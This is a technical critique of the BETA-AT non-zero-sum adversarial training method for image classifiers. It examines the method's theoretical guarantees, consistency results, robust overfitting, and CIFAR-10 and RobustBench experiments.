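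$$m \;\le\; S \;\le\; m + \frac{\log(K-1)}{\mu}.$$

Robey and colleagues make a sign error when they justify the bound. They note that entropy is positive, which is true for spread-out weights, but their objective adds the entropy, which raises the value.

With ten classes and $\mu=1$, $S$ can be too high by as much as 2.2. If all nine attacks fail with a margin of −1, $S$ is 1.2, so a positive value no longer proves that an adversarial example exists. The attacker is again maximising an upper bound, which was the objection to cross-entropy. If all the classes had to share one perturbation, then at $\mu=1$ the cross-entropy would equal $\log(1+e^S)$, and maximising $S$ would be the same as maximising cross-entropy.

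The algorithm avoids this because each class has its own perturbation. $S$ rises whenever any $M_j$ rises, so it is still best to maximise each margin separately, as BETA does. Subtracting $\log(K-1)/\mu$ from $S$ makes it a true lower bound without changing which perturbations are best. The error therefore invalidates the stated reason for the guarantee but does not weaken the attacks.

The trainer's side is harder to fix. Suppose that one of nine attacks barely succeeds, with a negative margin of 0.05, that the other eight end with negative margins of −1, and that each attack brings only its own target class near the correct one. With $\mu=1$, the successful attack gets 26% of the weight, and the weighted average of the base-2 cross-entropies is about 0.61. The worst-case 0-1 loss for this image is 1, so the average is not an upper bound on it. BETA-AT would train on the successful perturbation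 alone, where the cross-entropy is 1.04. A larger $\mu$ moves the smoothed loss towards that value, but the trainer makes less use of the other eight perturbations.

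## What the formulation does and does not guarantee

Standard adversarial training bounds the robust error if the attacker finds the exact maximum of the cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues' claim that the shared surrogate loss "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers" is therefore too strong. The non-zero-sum objective gives a tighter bound, and its attacker has one guarantee that the cross-entropy attacker lacks.

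### Two bounds on the robust error

Let $L_2$ be the cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$, so that every misclassified input has a loss of at least 1. For a given image, let $\eta_M$ be the allowed perturbation with the largest negative margin and $\eta_{CE}$ the one with the highest cross-entropy. Then

$$\max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon} e(\theta,\eta) = e(\theta,\eta_M) \le L_2(\theta,x+\eta_M,y) \le L_2(\theta,x+\eta_{CE},y).$$

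The equality is Proposition 1. The first inequality holds because $L_2$ is never below the 0-1 loss, and the second because $\eta_{CE}$ has the highest cross-entropy of all allowed perturbations, including $\eta_M$. Averaging over the images gives

$$\text{robust error} \le \text{non-zero-sum objective} \le \text{min-max objective}.$$

The bound from the min-max objective doesn't depend on the margin attacker. If any allowed perturbation fools the classifier, $L_2$ is at least 1 at that perturbation, so its maximum is at least 1. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) uses the same argument for two classes and a broad family of losses. The robust error is at most the worst-case surrogate loss divided by the loss at a score of zero. For cross-entropy, the loss at a score of zero is $\log 2$.

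Robey and colleagues reached a weaker conclusion because they considered only $e(\theta,\eta_{CE})$, the error at the perturbation the attacker picks. The maximum cross-entropy also bounds the error at every other perturbation available to the attacker.

In their three-class case, an adversarial example exists, so the worst-case 0-1 loss is 1. The base-2 cross-entropy is 1.33 at the margin attacker's perturbation and 1.40 at the cross-entropy attacker's, which gives the chain $1 \le 1.33 \le 1.40$. Yet the cross-entropy attacker causes no error. Counting its errors can therefore understate the robust error, even though the loss it reaches is a valid upper bound. With an exact margin attacker, the count equals the robust error. This advantage matters most when testing a classifier.

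The number of classes $K$ limits how much the two bounds can differ. Let $m$ be the largest negative margin that any allowed perturbation achieves. At $\eta_M$, the cross-entropy in natural logarithms is at least $\log(1+e^m)$. At $\eta_{CE}$, none of the $K-1$ negative margins exceeds $m$, so the cross-entropy is at most $\log(1+(K-1)e^m)$. The difference is therefore at most $\log(K-1)$, which is 2.2 for ten classes, or 3.2 in base 2.

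A tighter bound does not guarantee a more robust classifier. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives the correct class slightly more than 10% probability at every allowed input and splits the rest evenly. It never makes a mistake, but its base-2 cross-entropy is about 3.3. A second classifier gives one wrong class slightly more than 50% and the correct class slightly less. It is always wrong, but its cross-entropy is about 1. Attacks make no difference to either classifier, so the min-max and non-zero-sum objectives are both lower for the one that is always wrong.

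In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) proved that, at any positive budget, they can construct data and two classifiers such that the first has no robust error and the second has a robust error arbitrarily close to 1, yet the second has the lower worst-case cross-entropy. The same holds for the margin loss and for DLR, the loss used in AutoAttack. They also proved that a loss always ranks classifiers by robust accuracy only if it is the 0-1 loss, up to rescaling and a constant for each label. On CIFAR-10, they found pairs of trained networks where, under their attacks, the network with the lower cross-entropy had the higher classification error.

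This kind of misranking also occurs without an attacker, because cross-entropy depends on how confident a prediction is as well as whether it is correct. Giving the attacker a separate objective does not remove the problem, since the trainer still minimises cross-entropy.

### When the cross-entropy attacker can miss an error

Suppose the exact cross-entropy attacker fails on an image that has an adversarial example. Because its perturbation causes no error, all negative margins there are at most 0, and the cross-entropy is at most $\log(1+(K-1)) = \log K$. At the best adversarial example, the cross-entropy is at least $\log(1+e^m)$. The attacker chose the higher cross-entropy, so

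$$\log(1+e^m) \le \log K, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad m \le \log(K-1).$$

The exponential of a negative margin is the wrong class's probability divided by the correct class's. With ten classes, the attacker will therefore find an adversarial example if some allowed perturbation makes a wrong class more than nine times as probable as the correct one, though not necessarily with that perturbation.

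Only an unusual network would reach this limit. It would have to make all ten classes almost equally probable at one allowed perturbation, and at another give about 90% of the probability to a single wrong class and the remaining 10% to the correct class. The three-class example stays well below its own limit of $\log 2$, or 0.69. The cross-entropy attacker fails there only for budgets up to 1, where the largest margin is 0.41.

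The maximum cross-entropy also shows whether the attack could have missed an adversarial example. Le and colleagues calculated that the cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$ for any misclassified input and can approach $\log K$ for a correctly classified one. So if the maximum is below $\log 2$, the image has no adversarial example, and if it is above $\log K$, the attacker has found one. With ten classes, a miss is possible only when the maximum is between 0.69 and 2.30.

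The limit grows with the number of classes, so the choice of objective could matter more on problems with more classes. Le and colleagues tested one ResNet-18 on each of three datasets with several attacks, including Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and the minimum-margin attack, which optimises a margin.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| $\log(K-1)$ | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
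| Budget | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Accuracy under Auto-PGD, cross-entropy (%) | 58.39 | 33.55 | 29.36 |
| Accuracy under minimum-margin attack (%) | 56.01 | 27.90 | 25.66 |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | 55.54 | 27.68 | 25.26 |

The margin attack caused the networks to misclassify an additional 2.4% of images on CIFAR-10, 5.7% on CIFAR-100 and 3.7% on ImageNet. These differences reflect both the objective and the search, since neither attack finds exact maxima and they search differently. The networks and budgets also differ between datasets, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the number of classes. They do suggest that on CIFAR-10, attacks using the two objectives usually succeed or fail on the same images.

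### With two classes the game is the same

With two classes, the two attackers have the same best perturbations, and $\log(K-1)$ is zero. The non-zero-sum objective therefore equals the min-max objective for every setting of the weights.

The usual approximate attacks also behave the same whether they use the cross-entropy or the margin. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is a positive multiple of the margin's gradient. PGD uses only the sign of each component, so it follows the same path from the same starting point, unless rounding turns a tiny gradient into zero.

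Training a network on two classes would test the 2023 explanation of robust overfitting, because the cross-entropy and margin objectives do not differ in that case. If the network overfits in the same way, robust overfitting can occur without a difference between the objectives, although that difference could still contribute when there are ten classes.

### What remains when attacks are approximate

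In practice, BETA may not find the largest negative margin, so an adversarial example may exist even when the margin it finds is negative. A positive margin still proves that one exists.

The bound on the robust error can then fail. Suppose the largest margin for an image is 0.1, but BETA finds a perturbation with a margin of only −0.5, where all other wrong classes have negligible probability. The base-2 cross-entropy at that perturbation is 0.68, while the worst-case 0-1 loss is 1. The min-max bound can fail in the same way if PGD doesn't reach the highest cross-entropy. In both cases, the computed training loss underestimates the objective for which the bound is guaranteed.

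A weaker bound survives if the size of the shortfall has a known limit. Suppose BETA always comes within $\delta$ of the largest negative margin. Whenever an adversarial example exists, BETA's margin is then above $-\delta$, and the base-2 cross-entropy at its perturbation is above $\log_2(1+e^{-\delta})$. Therefore

$$\text{robust error} \le \frac{\text{average } L_2 \text{ at BETA's perturbations}}{\log_2(1+e^{-\delta})}.$$

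The bound is 1.46 times the average loss when $\delta = 0.5$ and 5.5 times when $\delta = 2$. For a deep network, though, $\delta$ usually has no known limit. Robey leaves the convergence of BETA to future work, so BETA-AT as run in practice has no proven bound on the robust error.

### A reflected loss with a convergence proof

For a simpler kind of network, it is possible to prove that an attack with a separate objective comes close to its optimum. Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, studied problems with two classes. Let $z$ be the correct class's score minus the other class's, so that the cross-entropy is $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$. The trainer minimises this loss, while the attacker maximises its reflection about the origin,

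$$\ell_-(z) = -\ell(-z) = -\log(1+e^{z}).$$

The reflected loss is a lower bound on the 0-1 loss, the kind of objective that Robey and colleagues later recommended for attackers. The attacker can recognise an error when the reflected loss rises above $-\log 2$, the value at which the classes tie. The threshold cannot be 0 because the reflected loss is always negative.

With two classes, the reflected loss has the same best perturbations as cross-entropy, but its gradient differs in size. If the network is confidently correct with $z=5$, the slope with respect to $z$ has a size of 0.007 for cross-entropy and 0.993 for the reflected loss. An attack whose steps depend on the gradient's size therefore barely moves when it uses cross-entropy. The reflected loss lets it move quickly at first, and the gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds.

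Mianjy and Arora's theorems concern two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained. The activation function is the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a factor $\alpha$. The attacker can move the input an $\ell_2$ distance of at most $\nu$. Mianjy and Arora call an attack $\beta$-effective if it causes a misclassification by a margin of at least $\beta$ when the weights are scaled to a standard size.

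The first theorem states that if a sufficiently effective attack exists, PGD on the reflected loss reaches at least half the best attack's value, minus an error that shrinks in proportion to the number of steps. An attack's value is the slope of the cross-entropy, which lies between 0 and 1 and is largest for confident errors. The required $\beta$ grows with the budget and with the difference between $\alpha$ and 1.

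The second theorem covers the whole training process and assumes that the inputs are bounded and that a linear boundary separates the classes with a margin $\gamma$ larger than $\nu$. Training then needs a number of updates proportional to $1/((\gamma-\nu)^2\varepsilon^2)$, each with a number of attack steps proportional to $\nu^2/\varepsilon$, to bring the share of inputs with a $\beta$-effective attack below $2\varepsilon$. The result holds for any network width and any bounded starting weights. It also covers performance on new data, because every update uses a fresh example.

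These assumptions are far from image classification with a deep network. Under them, a linear classifier would be enough. Except in the linear case, the theorem also doesn't cover attacks that barely succeed, because finding one can take arbitrarily many steps. Mianjy and Arora list a principled extension to more than two classes as an open problem.

### Did reflecting the loss help?

Mianjy and Arora wrote that reflecting the loss had no significant effect on test performance. Robey and colleagues, describing the same work, wrote that it improved robustness. Each description fits one of the experiments.

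The first experiment used the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST and a two-layer network with 100 hidden units. The table gives the share of test images misclassified under two $\ell_2$ attacks, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Error under PGD on cross-entropy (%) | Error under PGD on reflected loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without attacks | 0.3 | 25.6 |
| $\ell_\infty$ PGD, cross-entropy | 0.3 | 5.0 |
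| $\ell_\infty$ PGD, reflected loss | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| $\ell_2$ PGD, cross-entropy | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| $\ell_2$ PGD, reflected loss | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Here the reflected loss did improve robustness. For networks trained with $\ell_2$ attacks, the error under the stronger attack fell from 3.4% to 0.8%. The improvement must have come from a better search, since the best perturbations are the same for both losses. Two sign-based attacks, FGSM and an iterated version of it, gave identical errors with and without reflection for every network, as expected from the two-class argument.

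The table is also relevant to the claim of "ineffective defenders". PGD on cross-entropy was a very weak attack on the ordinary network. It found errors on only 0.3% of images, while the reflected version found them on 25.6%. Training on the weak attack still cut the error under the reflected attack to 3.4%. Mianjy and Arora concluded that adversarial training does not need a strong attack to succeed.

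The second experiment used CIFAR-10, where the objectives do differ. To handle ten classes, the attacker tried to raise the probability of whichever wrong class was already the most probable. Mianjy and Arora trained a PreAct ResNet at every combination of four budgets and four attack step counts, and tested each network with 50-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was higher with the reflected loss than with ordinary cross-entropy in 5 of the 16 settings and lower in 11. The largest difference was 0.6 points, and cross-entropy was ahead by 0.1 points on average. For example, training with 16 steps at 8/255 gave 48.9% with cross-entropy and 48.8% with the reflected loss.

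So the reflected loss helped when it could only improve the attacker's search, but had no measurable effect when it changed the attacker's goal. This is only weak evidence against the 2023 argument, because the attack was not BETA. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that targeting only the leading wrong class can fail when targeting another class would succeed. Gowal and colleagues had found the same weakness in the ordinary margin loss. Training lasted only 20 epochs, so the experiment could not show whether the reflected loss reduces robust overfitting late in training.

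### Consistency and calibration

An upper bound is most useful when the loss can get close to zero. If the labels are noisy or the classes overlap, even the best classifier has a substantial loss, and the bound may provide little information about its errors. Statisticians therefore ask whether a surrogate loss is consistent. A surrogate is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose average surrogate loss approaches the lowest possible value also has an error rate that does so.

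Calibration is the corresponding property at a single input. Suppose an input has label A 70% of the time and label B 30%. A calibrated loss reaches its lowest average value only at scores that favour A. In ordinary classification, the two properties are equivalent. A convex loss of the margin has both if it slopes downwards at zero, as two-class cross-entropy does.

This equivalence fails under attack because the loss at one input then depends on the classifier's scores at all the inputs around it. Robey and colleagues write that Bao et al. (2020) and Meunier et al. (2022) claimed that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers under attack, although some non-convex losses are. They add that Awasthi et al. (2021) disputed this claim and extended the analysis beyond linear classifiers. *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022)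 reports a stronger negative result from Awasthi and colleagues, which is that for one class of linear functions, no min-max surrogate is consistent.

Meunier and colleagues also proved that no convex loss is consistent under attack if the classifier can be any function. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, then found the exact condition. For two classes, a loss $\phi$ of the margin is consistent under attack if and only if

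$$\inf_{\alpha} \frac{\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)}{2} < \phi(0).$$

The left side is the lowest average loss at an input whose two labels are equally likely. For a convex loss, the average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ is at least $\phi(0)$, so the condition fails. A score of exactly zero is then optimal at such an input, and scores just above or below zero give almost the same average loss. The attacker can exploit this because a small change in the score across zero changes the predicted class.

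In the counterexample, both classes have the same uniform distribution over a ball, and the budget is large enough to move any point in the ball to any other. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a robust error of 1/2, the lowest possible. A classifier whose score is 0.01 at the centre and −0.01 everywhere else has a robust error of 1, because an attacker can move any input to a point where the prediction is wrong. Yet its worst-case base-2 cross-entropy is only 1.007, compared with a minimum of 1. Shrinking both scores towards zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to that minimum, while the robust error stays at 1.

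The earlier bound still holds here, since $1 \le 1.007$, but it does not help find the better classifier, whose loss is almost the same.

Some non-convex losses avoid the problem. The $\rho$-margin loss is 1 for any wrong prediction, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to $\rho$, and stays at 0 after that. With $\rho=1$, the scores 1 and −1 have losses of 0 and 1, which average 0.5, below $\phi(0)=1$. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the robust error is never further above its lowest possible value than the $\rho$-margin loss is above its own. But the loss is flat for all misclassified inputs, so they provide no gradient during training.

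With two classes, a margin attacker cannot restore consistency, because the non-zero-sum objective with cross-entropy is then identical to the min-max objective and the same counterexample applies. Robey names a consistency analysis of BETA as future work, but the two-class case already shows that the formulation is not consistent for every distribution. The inconsistency arises because the trainer still uses a convex loss.

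The failure may not matter for ordinary images. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, under reasonable assumptions about the data, a convex loss is consistent for a particular distribution exactly when the most robust classifier is unique in a certain sense. It is not unique in the counterexample, because always predicting one class is as good as always predicting the other.

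Frank's 2025 paper turned this into bounds on the excess robust error. If some classifier has no robust error, for example because inputs from different classes are always more than twice the attack budget apart, the robust error is at most the excess cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$. If every input has a 25% chance of carrying the less common label, and the attacker cannot bring the two groups of inputs together, the excess robust error is at most about 20 times the excess cross-entropy. For two overlapping bell curves of equal width, the bound gets worse as the budget approaches half the distance between their centres, and fails when the budget reaches that distance.

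Small-budget image attacks are probably closest to the first case, because the budget is meant to be too small to change the true label. For such data, minimising the worst-case cross-entropy is a sound strategy given unlimited data, a flexible enough classifier and exact attacks.

Most of this theory covers binary classification. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) extends part of it to more than two classes, with a family of smooth losses for adversarial training. Its bounds apply to a restricted set of classifiers instead of all possible functions, which better matches training a particular kind of network. The resulting algorithms minimise a single regularised loss, so changing the surrogate loss is another way to obtain guarantees, without a game in which the attacker and the trainer have different objectives.

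### From a loss mismatch to overfitting

None of these guarantees rules out robust overfitting. The chain of bounds holds when every average is taken over the same images, so a low training loss guarantees a low robust error only on the training images. The robust error on the test images is bounded by the test loss, which training does not minimise.

Even with exact attacks, a perfect solution to the non-zero-sum problem would not rule out a classifier that memorises CIFAR-10. Within the allowed range around each training image, this classifier predicts that image's label with near certainty, and everywhere else it predicts "ship". It can exist as long as the ranges around images from different classes do not overlap. Its robust training error is zero and both training objectives are almost zero, but it is wrong 90% of the time on a balanced test set with no images close to the training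 images. Ruling it out requires a result about how much data BETA-AT needs, which Robey also leaves to future work.

The "weak attackers" argument has another difficulty. An attack that misses adversarial examples makes a network look more robust than it is, whereas robust overfitting is a rise in the errors that the attack does find. Robey and colleagues' learning curves show robust test accuracy falling under PGD-20, which maximises the same cross-entropy as the PGD-10 attack used in training. That fall does not include the errors that PGD-20 misses.

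The mismatch also exists on the training images and before the learning rate drops, yet robust accuracy still improves in both cases. The mismatch alone therefore cannot explain why robust accuracy falls only on test images and only late in training.

BETA-AT could still reduce robust overfitting indirectly, for reasons unrelated to its guarantees. The two attackers produce different training examples, even on images where both succeed, and a network might memorise one set less readily than the other. BETA-AT could also overfit less simply because it fits the training images less closely, as early stopping does. An experiment to separate these possibilities would have to change only the attacker's objective and compare networks that are equally robust on their training images.

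## The experiments against standard adversarial training

Robey and colleagues tested BETA-AT on CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-18 with each method at the usual budget of 8/255. They compared it with FGSM training, standard adversarial training on PGD-10 examples (PGD-AT), TRADES and MART. TRADES and MART also used ten attack steps. They trained three versions of BETA-AT, with 5, 10 and 20 steps for each class.

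The experiments evaluated each method at its last checkpoint and at its best one, chosen using held-out images. The table gives accuracy on the test images, with the best checkpoint first and the last one second. The BETA attack in the table takes ten steps per class.

| Training method | Clean (%) | PGD-40 (%) | PGD-10 (%) | APGD (%) | BETA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.96 → 75.43 | 42.66 → 1.62 | 42.64 → 1.49 | 41.56 → 0.00 | 40.30 → 0.04 |
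| PGD-AT | 83.71 → 83.21 | 45.91 → 39.45 | 46.74 → 39.90 | 44.36 → 42.62 | 43.64 → 40.21 |
| TRADES | 81.64 → 81.42 | 47.76 → 42.92 | 47.85 → 42.31 | 43.34 → 41.33 | 44.31 → 40.97 |
| MART | 78.80 → 77.20 | 48.41 → 41.55 | 49.08 → 41.12 | 45.00 → 42.90 | 44.81 → 41.22 |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 87.02 → 86.67 | 43.94 → 42.56 | 44.02 → 43.22 | 41.44 → 41.02 | 42.62 → 42.61 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37 → 85.30 | 45.22 → 45.00 | 45.67 → 45.39 | 44.32 → 44.12 | 44.54 → 44.36 |
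| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11 → 81.72 | 49.20 → 48.70 | 49.96 → 48.67 | 45.27 → 45.25 | 46.91 → 45.90 |

FGSM training ended in catastrophic overfitting, so it is a poor baseline for robust overfitting. Oddly, its best checkpoint classified 94.26% of FGSM-attacked images correctly but only 81.96% of clean ones. This can happen because the direction of the FGSM step depends on the true label, so a network trained on such images can learn to predict the label from the perturbation. A network that does this has usually lost its robustness to PGD, yet this one still scored 42.64% under PGD-10. Robey and colleagues do not explain why the checkpoint did better on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones while keeping this robustness.

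The comparison does not include a network trained without attacks. Such a network usually does well on clean images and fails on almost all attacked ones. In another chapter of the dissertation, Robey reports that one such network, trained on MNIST, scored 99.37% on clean images and 0.01% under attack, while PGD-AT scored 99.16% and 94.45%.

### The decline late in training

Between the best and last checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 6.84 points for PGD-AT, 5.54 for TRADES and 7.96 for MART, but by 0.28 for ten-step BETA-AT. Robey and colleagues also plotted accuracy under PGD-20 throughout training. PGD-AT's robust test accuracy jumped after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 and then declined, as it had in the experiments of Rice and colleagues, while BETA-AT's showed no such decline.

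PGD-AT's decline looks much smaller under APGD, from 44.36% to 42.62%, but the second figure is suspect. The same network scored 39.90% under PGD-10 and 39.45% under PGD-40. APGD is supposed to be the stronger attack, yet PGD-40 caused at least 317 more errors on the 10,000 test images. MART's last checkpoint has the same problem, with 42.90% under APGD and 41.12% under PGD-10.

Robey and colleagues don't comment on these scores, and they don't state how many steps APGD took or which loss it maximised. APGD was the strongest attack in the table on all six BETA-AT checkpoints, which is evidence against a weak setting as the cause of the anomaly. Another possible explanation is that the columns come from different saved networks. There is also a smaller inconsistency at the last checkpoint, where TRADES scored higher under 40 steps of PGD than under 10. This could happen because PGD returns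 its final point even if an earlier one was better.

One can compare the methods by each network's lowest score across the columns, which is the tightest available upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

| Training method | Lowest score, best checkpoint (%) | Lowest score, last checkpoint (%) | Decline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 43.64 | 39.45 | 4.19 |
| TRADES | 43.34 | 40.97 | 2.37 |
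| MART | 44.81 | 41.12 | 3.69 |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 41.44 | 41.02 | 0.42 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 44.32 | 44.12 | 0.20 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 45.27 | 45.25 | 0.02 |

BETA-AT still declines much less than the baselines. If APGD was too weak on the last PGD-AT and MART checkpoints, the APGD results understate how much those two methods overfitted. Correcting them would strengthen the case for BETA-AT.

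The table has no error bars. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 45% has a sampling error of about 0.5 points, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain PGD-AT's decline. The variation between training runs is unknown, but the three versions of BETA-AT are separate runs, and none fell by more than 1.38 points under any attack in the table. The smallest fall for PGD-AT, TRADES or MART was 1.74 points.

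For this network and dataset, there is therefore good evidence that BETA-AT declines less late in training. Robey and colleagues' stronger claim, that it "eliminates" robust overfitting, fits the ten-step version better than the twenty-step one, which lost 1.29 points under PGD-10 and 1.01 under BETA. Part of any such loss comes from selection, because the best checkpoint is the one that happened to score highest on the held-out images.

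A smaller decline in robustness did not always mean a more robust final network. Five-step BETA-AT was not very robust even before its decline, and its last checkpoint scored 41.02% under APGD, below those of PGD-AT, TRADES and MART.

### Robustness at the best checkpoint

With early stopping, PGD-AT and ten-step BETA-AT had nearly the same accuracy under APGD, at 44.36% and 44.32%. Ten-step BETA-AT was 1.07 points less accurate than PGD-AT under PGD-10 and 0.90 points more accurate under BETA, the attack it used in training. MART beat ten-step BETA-AT under all four attacks in the table. Twenty-step BETA-AT beat PGD-AT, TRADES and MART under all four, by 0.27 to 3.29 points, but needed about sixteen times as many gradient computations per training image as PGD-AT.

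Robey and colleagues describe BETA-AT's robustness as comparable to that of standard methods, which is a fair summary of these scores. In *A message to the AC*, an unsigned working copy of their replies to reviewers of an earlier NeurIPS submission, they told a reviewer concerned about performance that "our method doesn't significantly improve performance" and that they had not claimed an improvement as a contribution.

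The baselines are weak compared with earlier work. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped PreAct ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 53.1% under PGD-10, more than six points above the PGD-AT network here and three points above the best twenty-step BETA-AT network, although the architectures differ slightly.

Robey and colleagues did not report AutoAttack scores for their networks. AutoAttack includes two versions of APGD, so BETA-AT would probably have scored lower under it than its best result under APGD alone, which was 45.27%. Early-stopped standard adversarial training has scored higher than 45.27% under the full AutoAttack on similar networks. The baselines of Dong and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both scored just under 48%, and another group's scored 47.51%.

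These comparisons do not show that BETA-AT is worse than PGD-AT under the same conditions. The PGD-AT network that Robey and colleagues trained also fell short of earlier results, so the shortfall probably comes from the training recipe both methods shared, which the paper does not describe in full. A better recipe might raise BETA-AT's scores too, but it might also bring back some of the overfitting. Until someone tests BETA-AT against a stronger baseline, the claim of equal robustness holds only within this experiment.

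### Clean accuracy

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA-AT classified 85.37% of clean images correctly, compared with 83.71% for PGD-AT, 81.64% for TRADES and 78.80% for MART. Its lead over PGD-AT grew to 2.09 points at the last checkpoint. The abstract omits this result, though it is one of the more favourable in the table.

The advantage depends on how many steps BETA takes. As the number of steps rises from 5 to 10 to 20, clean accuracy at the best checkpoint falls from 87.02% to 85.37% to 82.11%, while accuracy under APGD rises from 41.44% to 44.32% to 45.27%. Training with fewer steps gives higher clean accuracy and less robustness, as training against weaker attacks often does. Five steps of 2/255 add up to 10/255, too little to cross the full allowed range of 16/255. The change between 10 and 20 steps is more surprising and suggests that the ten-step attack had not converged.

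Compared with PGD-AT, five-step BETA-AT has 3.31 points more clean accuracy and 2.92 points less accuracy under APGD, so it mainly trades robustness for clean accuracy. Twenty-step BETA-AT has 1.60 points less clean accuracy and 0.91 points more accuracy under APGD. Only ten-step BETA-AT clearly improves clean accuracy with no meaningful loss under APGD, but this is one comparison from one training run, and its accuracy under PGD-10 was lower than PGD-AT's. The table therefore gives some evidence that ten-step BETA-AT balances clean and robust accuracy better than PGD-AT, but not that BETA-AT improves clean accuracy in general.

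### Whether the objective made the difference

One reviewer thought it was an exaggeration to call the use of a surrogate loss "fundamentally flawed". In *A message to the AC*, Robey and colleagues replied that BETA-AT changes only the attacker's loss and eliminates robust overfitting, so it "follows logically" that the attacker's surrogate loss is the flaw that causes the overfitting.

BETA-AT changes the search as well as the objective, replacing PGD-AT's single attack per image with nine targeted ones. The optimiser may also differ, since the paper does not state which one BETA-AT used. Any of these differences could affect how readily the network overfits.

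Two further training runs would help separate them. The first would run PGD on cross-entropy nine times from different starting points and train on the example with the highest loss. This needs about as much computation as BETA-AT but keeps the game zero-sum. The second would run a single attack on the largest negative margin, which changes the objective but needs only about as much computation as PGD-AT. If the late decline were absent only in the runs with a margin objective, the 2023 explanation would have much better support. Mianjy and Arora's CIFAR-10 experiment with a reflected loss resembles the second run, but it lasted only 20 epochs.

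Ten-step BETA-AT takes roughly eight times as much computation as standard adversarial training, which also matters for practical use. In an appendix, Robey and colleagues plot time per epoch against accuracy under PGD-20 for BETA-AT, PGD-AT and TRADES, each with 5, 10 and 20 steps. They describe BETA-AT there as "significantly more resource intensive" than the other two, whereas the wording in the draft replies had been "slightly longer epochs". The plot does not include PGD-AT with as much computation as BETA-AT.

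Early stopping avoids most of the decline with much less computation. It requires a held-out set and regular robustness tests during training, but training can end sooner. Robey and colleagues argued in *A message to the AC* that the last checkpoint better reflects the quality of a formulation, and that people without a validation set need a strong last checkpoint. They added that their algorithm was the first to produce one.

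This last claim overlooks earlier work. On CIFAR-10, adversarial weight perturbation, temporal ensembling and the weight-perturbing version of MLCAT had already kept the last checkpoint close to the best one. The BETA-AT experiments include none of these methods as baselines. A reviewer asked how BETA-AT compared with other ways of reducing robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues replied that they had added a discussion of the papers and that they aimed to justify a formulation, not to show that one algorithm was better than another.

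### One dataset and one architecture

The four NeurIPS reviewers gave the earlier submission scores of 4, 4, 5 and 7, where 4 meant a borderline rejection. Two asked for more datasets and larger networks. One doubted that results on a single dataset and architecture could show that BETA-AT eliminates robust overfitting.

In *A message to the AC*, Robey and colleagues replied that the papers on TRADES and MART had similarly narrow experiments, and that ResNet-18 was already fairly large. They asked whether there was any reason to expect different results on larger models. They also pointed out that earlier papers on adversarial training had not included error bars either.

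Comparison with similar papers is a reasonable way to decide whether to publish, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence for a general claim. Robust overfitting also occurs on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the 2023 argument applies to any problem with more than two classes. If the shared loss causes the decline, separating the objectives should also reduce it on those datasets. Rice and colleagues also found that the size of the decline depended on network width, so results for one width may not carry over exactly to another.

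The amount of computation required is an obvious obstacle on datasets with many classes. Robey and colleagues suggested that SBETA-AT, the smoothed variant, might be needed there, but it requires just as many attacks, and the paper reports no results for it. On SVHN, the computation per image would be about the same as on CIFAR-10, since both have only ten classes.

Later presentations did not expand the experiments. Cevher's lecture on the work of Robey and colleagues shows learning curves and a results table for BETA-AT, both for CIFAR-10.

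### BETA as a test of robustness

Robey and colleagues also used BETA to test nine CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained and listed on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Most of these networks are much larger than ResNet-18. BETA used RMSprop and took 30 steps for each wrong class from a single start. Targeted APGD also took 30 steps from a single start, while AutoAttack ran with its default settings, which include attacks of 100 steps.

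| Architecture | Accuracy under BETA (%) | Under targeted APGD (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 70.78 | 70.75 | 70.69 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 67.37 | 67.33 | 67.31 |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 66.75 | 66.71 | 66.58 |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 66.27 | 66.26 | 66.11 |
| Wide ResNet-A4 | 65.88 | 65.88 | 65.79 |
| Wide ResNet-106-16 | 64.73 | 64.71 | 64.64 |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 64.36 | 64.27 | 64.25 |
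| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 63.58 | 63.45 | 63.44 |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 63.38 | 63.37 | 63.35 |

BETA came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a difference of 3 to 17 test images. This is strong evidence that a simple attack on the margins can estimate robustness well, at least for networks like these. It is less informative about the bilevel formulation, because targeted APGD also attacks each wrong class separately, and with the same number of steps it was slightly stronger than BETA on eight networks and tied on the ninth.

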